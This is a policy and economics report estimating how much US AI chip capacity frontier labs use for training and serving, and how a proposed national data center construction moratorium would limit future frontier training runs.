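# How much US AI compute frontier training runs use, and how much more they could take under a construction freeze

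## What would a construction freeze stop, and why does the training share matter?

A construction freeze on AI data centers is a national ban on building new ones, sometimes combined with a ban on enlarging or upgrading existing ones. It limits how many AI chips a country can house, but not how their owners use them. If a company has a million chips when the ban starts and is training its next model on 50,000 of them, it can train the following model on 100,000 without any new construction by moving chips from other work.

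How much a freeze would affect the most advanced AI depends heavily on how much of the installed stock of chips the largest training runs already use. Companies use the remaining chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments, and rank posts and advertisements, or rent them to other firms. If the largest run uses a small share of the stock, later runs can grow for a time by taking chips from these other uses, but if it already uses most of the stock, the freeze would limit their growth almost immediately.

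In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt data center construction across the United States. One of its aims, according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is to slow AI development so that democratic politics has time to "catch up". How well a halt would serve that aim depends on the share of existing compute used for frontier training. That share matters much less to the sponsors' other aims, such as holding down electricity bills and protecting local water and air.

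### The Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214 on March 25. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill of the same name in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9442 (2026), on June 24, with the same definition of a data center and the same ban.

That definition covers the buildings on a site or on connected sites under common ownership or control, together with their equipment and "other stationary items, such as server racks". A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first test is whether the site serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". This test has no power threshold, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". The second test requires a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, plus either the ability to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to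 a single rack or liquid cooling that reaches the hardware itself.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Twenty megawatts would run about 14,000 of them. The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts or more, so the 20-megawatt threshold hardly matters for frontier training, though it does matter for mid-sized sites whose owners might deny that they run AI "at scale".

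Under the ban, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The word "proceed" means the ban would stop half-finished sites as well as planned ones.

The moratorium has no end date. It lasts until Congress has passed laws that provide for federal review and approval of AI products before release, policies against job displacement, and sharing of AI wealth with the public. The laws must also ensure that any data center built afterwards does not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that it has local consent and uses union labor. One of the laws must expressly end the moratorium, so Congress could enact product review and still leave the freeze in place. Congress could also repeal the whole Act whenever it had the votes, so the moratorium is better described as indefinite than permanent.

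The bill does not restrict what operators run in their existing data centers. Pre-release review is a condition for lifting the ban and would not apply while the ban lasts, unless Congress passed it separately. The bill's findings cite the 2023 open letter calling on labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but its operative clause limits construction rather than training.

The Act would not automatically reveal the training share either. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing, among other things. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or how their time is divided between training and other work. The required contents are a minimum, so the Secretary could try to add those figures.

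The Secretary of Commerce would also have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. A lab could then not easily escape the freeze by building abroad with American hardware. Chipmakers would lose many foreign buyers as well as the new American sites, and would push to sell whatever they still made to existing American data centers, which might be their only remaining domestic market.

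### Whether new chips may replace old ones

It is unclear whether that outlet would remain, because the sponsors have described the ban in three ways. Both bills forbid the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers. A press release from Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces "upgrading" with "expansion of existing data centers". A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), is narrower still. It describes a ban on "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", which could exempt existing sites.

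The bill as written probably forbids operators from replacing old chips with better ones, even in the same building and on the same power line. Most people would probably call replacing five-year-old chips with current ones an upgrade, not an expansion. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment and names server racks, so new racks in an old hall look like an upgrade of the data center. In *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), the law firm Troutman also reads the Act as reaching existing centers. A court would start from the enacted words and give a press release little weight against them. An operator would still have a case to argue, and a later bill could easily adopt the "expansion" wording.

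Whether a freeze allows operators to replace chips in existing halls matters a great deal, because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed and draws about 1.4 times the power. A hall that swapped one for the other at constant chip power would gain roughly 60 percent in computing capacity, and later generations would add to that. The swap is seldom simple, because recent racks can draw more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, which many older halls lack. Replacement at full density can therefore require building work that a freeze might prohibit.

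The estimates in later sections therefore distinguish two cases.

A freeze that allows chip replacement stops operators from adding buildings or increasing their power supply. They can still fill halls that were complete when the freeze began, and replace old chips with new ones within the existing power limit. National computing capacity keeps rising, at a pace that depends on chip efficiency, the supply of new chips and owners' willingness to retire working hardware.

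A freeze that forbids replacement also freezes the stock of chips. Operators may replace a failed machine with a similar one, but may not install faster ones or fill empty halls. National capacity stays the same or falls slowly as hardware wears out, so a larger training run has to come from moving chips between uses, running them longer or using them more efficiently.

### Status after the November 2026 elections

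Neither bill has come near passage. In PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged the Act unlikely to advance in either chamber when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. The House sent its version to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees the day it was introduced. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) listed 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and no further action.

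The elections changed the politics around the bill more than its formal position. Democrats won both chambers. On November 17, a group of sitting and incoming House Democrats held a press conference at the Capitol to demand the bill's passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A week earlier, Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to a Washington Examiner story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. His version would last until Congress guaranteed taxpayers against rate increases, a condition that is much easier to meet than those in the Sanders bill and is unrelated to the pace of AI development.

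A freeze still faces large obstacles. Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a similar proposal would probably return but that its support was unclear (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). *Daily on Energy* reported on November 18 that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce until the handover, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

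Guthrie's likely successor is Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who endorsed a moratorium in June. But by July he planned to seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs first, and a moratorium only if those failed, according to his interview in Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026). At that time, neither House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries nor Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had endorsed a halt. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), economist Matt Hasan distinguished politicians who want to hold data center companies accountable from those prepared to stop construction nationally. The first group is much larger. Any bill would also need either the signature of President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

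A national freeze in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, though less so than it did in March. State and local bans already exist. In July, New York became the first state to pause new permits, as Siegel noted, and Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had enacted moratoriums by March. These measures raise costs and cause delays, but only a national ban would cap the national total, because developers can respond to the others by building in another state.

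### Measuring chips and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. The basic unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. This report measures the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

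An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common reference for training. Dividing another chip's peak speed by this figure gives its value in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100e, and a mixed fleet has a single total. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often determine how fast a real job runs, and because the ratios change when chips are compared at a lower precision.

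A GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one unless the figure is listed by GPU model or converted to H100e.

No large job reaches peak speed. Chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves, and the total work follows from it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilization

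Training a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization takes 216 million GPU-hours. At a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip, the total is 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million × 0.4, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A lab could double that total by using 200,000 chips or by running the same chips for 180 days. Raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent would increase the total by a quarter. Only the first option needs more chips, and under a freeze those have to come from elsewhere in the existing stock.

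Different kinds of jobs compete for the stock. A final training run produces a model that the developer releases. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and post-training, which shapes it into something people can use. A frontier training run is one of the largest final runs of its time. Before it, researchers run many experiments, most of them much smaller, to test designs and data and discard what fails. Development compute is the total used for experiments, data generation, unreleased models and final runs. A company can use a lot of development compute while its final run takes only a modest part of it.

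Inference means running a trained model, whether for paying customers or for the lab's own staff. It now overlaps with training, because in much post-training the model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from their scores. Generating those attempts is technically inference, but it belongs to the final run when it helps produce the released model. Training once dominated spending on computing infrastructure, but inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Such a shift leaves more chips outside the final run, and a lab could draw on them if it decided that its next model mattered more than its current customers.

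A run's share of chips can differ widely from its share of chip-time. If the run above took place in an imaginary country with 2 million H100e, it would occupy 5 percent of the chips while it lasted but use only 1.2 percent of the chip-hours available in a year, because it ends after three months. The share of chips during the run is the better guide to how large a single run could become. Headroom is the largest share a run could take divided by the share it takes now. If a lab in that country could gather at most 20 percent of the stock for one run, its headroom would be four. If the run already occupied 20 percent, the headroom would be one, and under a freeze that forbids replacement, the lab could make progress only through longer runs, higher utilization and better algorithms.

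## How much AI compute is installed in the United States, and who uses it?

American data centers were running AI chips equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s (H100e) at the end of 2025, and will probably be running 24 to 30 million H100e by the end of 2026. No company or agency publishes a count, so both figures are estimates. They come from taking the chips sold worldwide, subtracting those that owners have not yet switched on, and multiplying by the fraction in the United States.

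### From chips sold to chips running

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates sales mainly by dividing the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (Google's partner in making TPUs) report to investors by estimated chip prices. It relies on company statements for Amazon's chips and on outside estimates for Huawei's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Retirements matter little because the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of all the capacity ever sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

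Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, not the 16-bit precision used above to introduce the H100e. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. Most chips speed up by a similar factor, so their H100e values hardly change. A B200, for example, counts as 2.5 H100e at 8 bits and 2.3 at 16. Raw chip counts are a much less reliable measure of compute because chips differ widely in speed. Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls on China, equals 0.15.

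Estimates of the total have changed as evidence came in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million in January 2026, when the data for late 2025 were still incomplete. Later that month, the group raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36 percent. In March, it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million, but its growth rate matches the one Epoch AI had published, so it is probably an earlier version of the same estimate and not an independent check. The estimate for a single type of chip could clearly be off by a third or more. The total is steadier, since Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of it and discloses more than the other suppliers.

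Many sold chips are not yet running. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, which still has to build the server and ship it to the data center. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by the end of that year it had cut this to "within weeks". Delays can be longer for a new generation of chips. For example, overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems in early 2025.

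If chips typically start running one quarter after they are sold, those running at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If the lag is two quarters, the total is about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that using a single lag for every chip probably gives too low a number, because quickly installed chips make up a disproportionate share of a fast-growing fleet. The calculations below use the midpoint, 14 million.

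The public figures for 2026 are growth rates rather than totals. Quarterly sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Voronoi's *Ranked* implies sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers had sold about 42 million H100e in total by the end of September 2026. Multiplying the year-earlier total of 16 million by 2.6 also gives about 42 million. Google's TPU shipments are consistent with this estimate, since 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 22 percent of that quarter's extrapolated sales, the same share as in late 2025.

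The extrapolation could still be somewhat high. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, though it isn't statistically significant. With a lag of one or two quarters, between 33 and 42 million H100e will be running worldwide at the end of 2026.

By the same extrapolation, makers will have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of the year, so 11 to 20 million will be in transit, in storage or partly installed. If a freeze began then, the chips bound for American sites could come online only if the freeze allowed companies to install new chips in finished data halls.

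### The American share

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The estimate uses customs records and domestic production data, so it counts chips by location, not by owner. Location is the relevant measure because a freeze would apply to every AI data center in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but would not stop a company from running the data centers it already has abroad.

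The 72 percent figure covers chips delivered over several years. Applying it to running chips assumes that American operators install hardware about as quickly as everyone else, and that the share has not changed much. An older Epoch AI measure supports the second assumption. It put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States in May 2025, and 15 percent in China. Smuggling adds a little uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even if the records wrongly placed all of the median amount in the United States, the American share would fall by about three percentage points.

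Taking 72 percent of 12 to 16 million gives 8.6 to 11.5 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025, or roughly 10 million at the midpoint. The same calculation gives 24 to 30 million for the end of 2026.

Outside researchers have located less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks individual sites using satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the global total. Evidence for the rest comes from financial reports and shipping records.

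### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data-center fleets. Their share is close to the American share only by coincidence, since they own many chips abroad and other companies own many in the United States.

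Google had the most, around 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Meta had about 2.3 million. That leaves about 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined, which all rent out chips on a large scale.

Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, even when one AI developer rents it full time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

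Chips can also change users quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that SpaceX had acquired along with the AI developer xAI, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. The Colossus 1 rental alone moved about 280,000 H100e of compute from xAI to a competitor without new construction.

### What the five frontier labs use

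Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American frontier labs had available worldwide in December 2025, for research, training and serving users combined.

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
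| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and a rough split between uses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and a rough split between uses |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company filings and satellite images |

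The five medians sum to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 to 51 percent of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5 and 7.5 million. Adding up the ends of the intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction.

OpenAI's computing capacity is among the best documented. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the delay before installation. An H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and about 1,450 with networking and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation,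 needs about 2,090 watts and is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had about three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells. Five chips in that ratio provide about 8 H100e and draw about 8.5 kilowatts, which works out at roughly 945 H100e per megawatt:

1,900 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes older, less efficient A100s and allows for errors in the inputs, and its median is 1.74 million.

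The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent probability that the company was counting only the power of its computing equipment, not that of whole facilities, which Epoch AI estimates is 20 to 50 percent higher because of cooling and other overheads. A complete site therefore needs about 1,700 to 2,200 watts per H100, more than the rough 1,400 given earlier. If OpenAI was counting whole facilities, it may have had only a little over 1 million H100e. But OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which at the prices of the time suggests it had about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

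The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. According to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, though cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which provide only about 750 H100e per megawatt, so its 1.4 gigawatts convert to about 1.2 million H100e, rather than the 1.3 million they would with OpenAI's mix of chips. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounted for about 470,000 of Anthropic's H100e.

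Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models this way, and its total includes them. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI models. Including them could raise the total by up to about a quarter, but OpenAI may not be able to train on them because Microsoft controls them.

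The labs' share has probably risen since. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. If both companies quadruple their capacity during 2026, as OpenAI did in 2025, they will together end the year with about 12 million H100e. That would be 28 to 36 percent of the chips running worldwide, up from 18 to 24 percent a year earlier.

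### Inside Google and Meta

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have wide intervals because their parent companies also use AI chips for many other purposes. Of Google's 5 million H100e, about 3.4 million were probably running at the end of 2025. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2025, and Google later forecast just over half for 2026. It is unclear whether Google measured these shares in chips, power or money.

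Google uses the cloud half both for outside customers and to serve its own Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI attributes 35 percent of the cloud half (interval 20 to 61 percent) and 57 percent of the other half (interval 40 to 81 percent) to DeepMind. Together, these shares amount to 46 percent of Google's running chips.

Only the even split between cloud and other uses comes from Google, and the rest is informed guesswork. For example, Google's business customers probably used Gemini less than they used Anthropic's models, which limits how much of the cloud half DeepMind could account for. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone used roughly 40 percent of all Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the even split, because training would take up four-fifths of the non-cloud half, and consumer use of Gemini would leave little or nothing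 for Google's other products.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 1.1 million H100e served Google's outside cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so the table above already includes part of this compute. About 0.7 million more ran Google's other products, including recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and ads each person sees.

Recommender systems probably take a larger part of Meta's fleet. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 52 percent of that went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an interval of 33 to 81 percent. That leaves about 0.8 million for recommenders and similar work.

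Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business and not to generative AI. Its chips may have been divided differently, because some capital spending has nothing to do with AI. If AI accounted for 70 percent of the total and the core business for 51 percent, including all the non-AI spending, recommenders might have received as little as 30 percent of the AI spending. In mid-2025, commentators on an industry podcast guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to its AI lab. Meta began hiring AI researchers at very high salaries that year and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share may well have grown.

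### US capacity by use

Epoch AI's figures for the labs are worldwide totals, so the share in the United States is a guess. Several of the largest known sites are in the United States, including Project Rainier, both Colossus data centers and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent, the United States has 80 percent of the compute outside China. These five labs probably have at least that share of their own compute in the United States. The table below counts 90 percent of American companies' chips as being in the United States, with a range of 80 to 100 percent, and all of SpaceXAI's.

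On this basis, the five labs used about 5.5 million of the 10 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025. That is about 55 percent, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. The labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

The least understood part of the stock is what remains after subtracting the compute used by the labs and the identifiable uses at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its users include smaller AI developers, companies that host open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), the in-house AI labs at Microsoft and Amazon, and groups working on images, video, speech, biology and robotics. No public source shows how much each of them uses.

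Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle owned 7 million H100e worldwide, of which about 5 million were probably running at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e, including some rented from Google and CoreWeave. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle therefore probably had at least 2 million running H100e left for other purposes.

In the table, "measured" means the main quantity comes from company disclosures, sales or customs data, or satellite images. "Guess" means it depends mostly on someone's judgment. The figure for Google's cloud customers excludes a rough estimate of Anthropic's use, and the range in the last row assumes that errors in the other rows are independent.

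| Use at the end of 2025 | US capacity (million H100e) | Plausible range | Share of US total | Measured or guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All running AI chips | 10 | 8.6–11.5 | 100% | Sales and US share measured; installation lag a guess |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.6 | 1.8–3.6 | 26% | OpenAI's power measured; Anthropic's power and both US portions guesses |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 6% | Mostly measured |
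| Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 | 1.4–3.6 | 23% | Parent companies' chips measured; labs' portions guesses |
| Google's cloud customers, except Anthropic | 0.7 | 0–1.4 | 7% | Guess, apart from Google's statement about its cloud half |
| Google's recommenders and other products | 0.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 7% | Guess |
| Meta's recommenders and other core business | 0.7 | 0.3–1.2 | 7% | Guess |
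| OpenAI models that Microsoft serves | 0.2 | 0–0.4 | 2% | Guess |
| All other users | 2.2 | 0–5 | 22% | Guess: the remainder after subtraction |

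## How do frontier labs divide their compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to spend roughly half to three quarters of their compute budgets on developing models and the rest on serving customers. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development spending in 2024. That share is now probably between 10 and 30 percent, but this is a guess because post-training has grown. Nearly all the evidence is in dollars, which are an imperfect measure of chip use, and little of it covers the other three frontier labs.

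### Development and serving customers

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so it must have spent more than that on research in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the amount to $2 billion. That brings development, meaning training and research, to about $5 billion, or 74 percent of the $6.8 billion total.

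A three-year schedule would only raise development's share to 77 percent. Microsoft's costs matter more, because the $1.8 billion presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have spent less on this than OpenAI spent on its own inference. If the two companies spent the same amount, development took 58 percent of all the compute behind OpenAI's models. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts.

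For 2025, only broader totals are available. Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays Financial Times figures of about $19 billion for research and development and close to $6 billion for sales and marketing. That leaves roughly $9 billion of the $34 billion for everything else, including the cost of running models for customers. These amounts mix chips with salaries and other expenses, but they limit how OpenAI could have split the $16.3 billion it reportedly paid for cloud compute that year between development and serving customers. If the whole $9 billion went on compute for customers, $7.3 billion, or 45 percent, was left for development. If serving customers cost half of OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue, the same share as in 2024, development got 60 percent. A roughly even split is a fair estimate, but it combines separate press reports that may not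 cover the same spending.

The estimate of Anthropic's split for 2025 is a little more certain. The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40 percent, meaning that the direct costs of serving customers took 60 percent of revenue. Epoch AI applied that share to revenue of $4.5 billion and inferred that inference cost $2.7 billion. Development therefore took 60 percent of the combined $6.8 billion.

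Anthropic has since published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which U.S. law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing appeared on October 26, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later. According to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the totals for the first half of each year, and Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) gives quarterly growth. Together, these figures imply spending of about $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and about $3.4 billion, $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion in the first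 three quarters of 2026.

If spending in the last quarter of 2025 was between that of the quarters before and after it, then based on those numbers the total for the year was between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion.

Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated "less than a third" went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Serving therefore cost less than $3 billion, and development cost about $6 billion or more if it made up the rest. Even if "most" means only slightly more than half, Anthropic spent more on development in those six months than in all of 2025.

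The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* supports the same conclusion. If 85 percent was the company's gross margin for the half-year, serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the compute bill.

The apparent rise in development's share, from 60 percent in 2025 to two thirds or more in early 2026, is weak evidence of a real shift. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and less than 19 cents in early 2026. Cheaper inference and strong demand could explain much of that drop, but Anthropic may also classify costs differently in its published accounts than in the figures that reached the press.

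The split for the third quarter is much less certain. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Serving customers accounted for at least half of the quarter's compute bill if all of that capacity was for them, but less than a third if serving cost the same fraction of revenue as before.

Anthropic typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will need. When they need less than it expected, researchers can use the spare chips. When they need more, the company has to take chips from research or rent more at a premium. The split between research and customers in a single quarter therefore partly reflects forecasting errors.

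| Company and period | Development ($ million) | Serving customers ($ million) | Development share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 6,500–10,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 40–60% | Guess from broader totals |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% | Press reports; inference inferred from margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 6,000 or more | Under 3,000 | Two thirds or more | Company filing, if all other compute was development |
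| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% | Company filing |

MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their development shares are high mainly because they had few paying customers. Z.ai, for example, earned only $27 million in the half-year when it spent $183 million on development compute.

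Evidence on the other frontier labs is indirect. SemiAnalysis's figure for Google DeepMind's training compute and Epoch AI's figure for the lab's total compute together imply that 87 percent goes to development, which seems too high for a lab whose Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. SpaceXAI decided to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which suggests that SpaceXAI had more chips than its own researchers and customers needed, but doesn't show how it divided the rest.

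### The share that final runs take

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of development spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

The OpenAI figure depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips that OpenAI used for it than about the total FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of renting them. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The (geometric) middle of each range gives:

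63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per GPU-hour ≈ $390 million

Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80 percent chance that the GPT-4.5 run cost between $200 million and $750 million, or 4 to 15 percent of OpenAI's development spending. The middle estimate is about four fifths of the $480 million that OpenAI's final runs cost in total. Without GPT-4.5, final runs would have taken about 2 percent of development spending, so the share can vary widely from year to year.

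GPT-4.5's training run accounted for about 8 percent of OpenAI's development spending for 2024 but lasted only about four months. If spending was steady over the year, the run used nearly a quarter of development compute during those months.

For most other models, Epoch AI starts from an estimate of total FLOP and converts it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

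The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu use the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 11 million H800-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 each.

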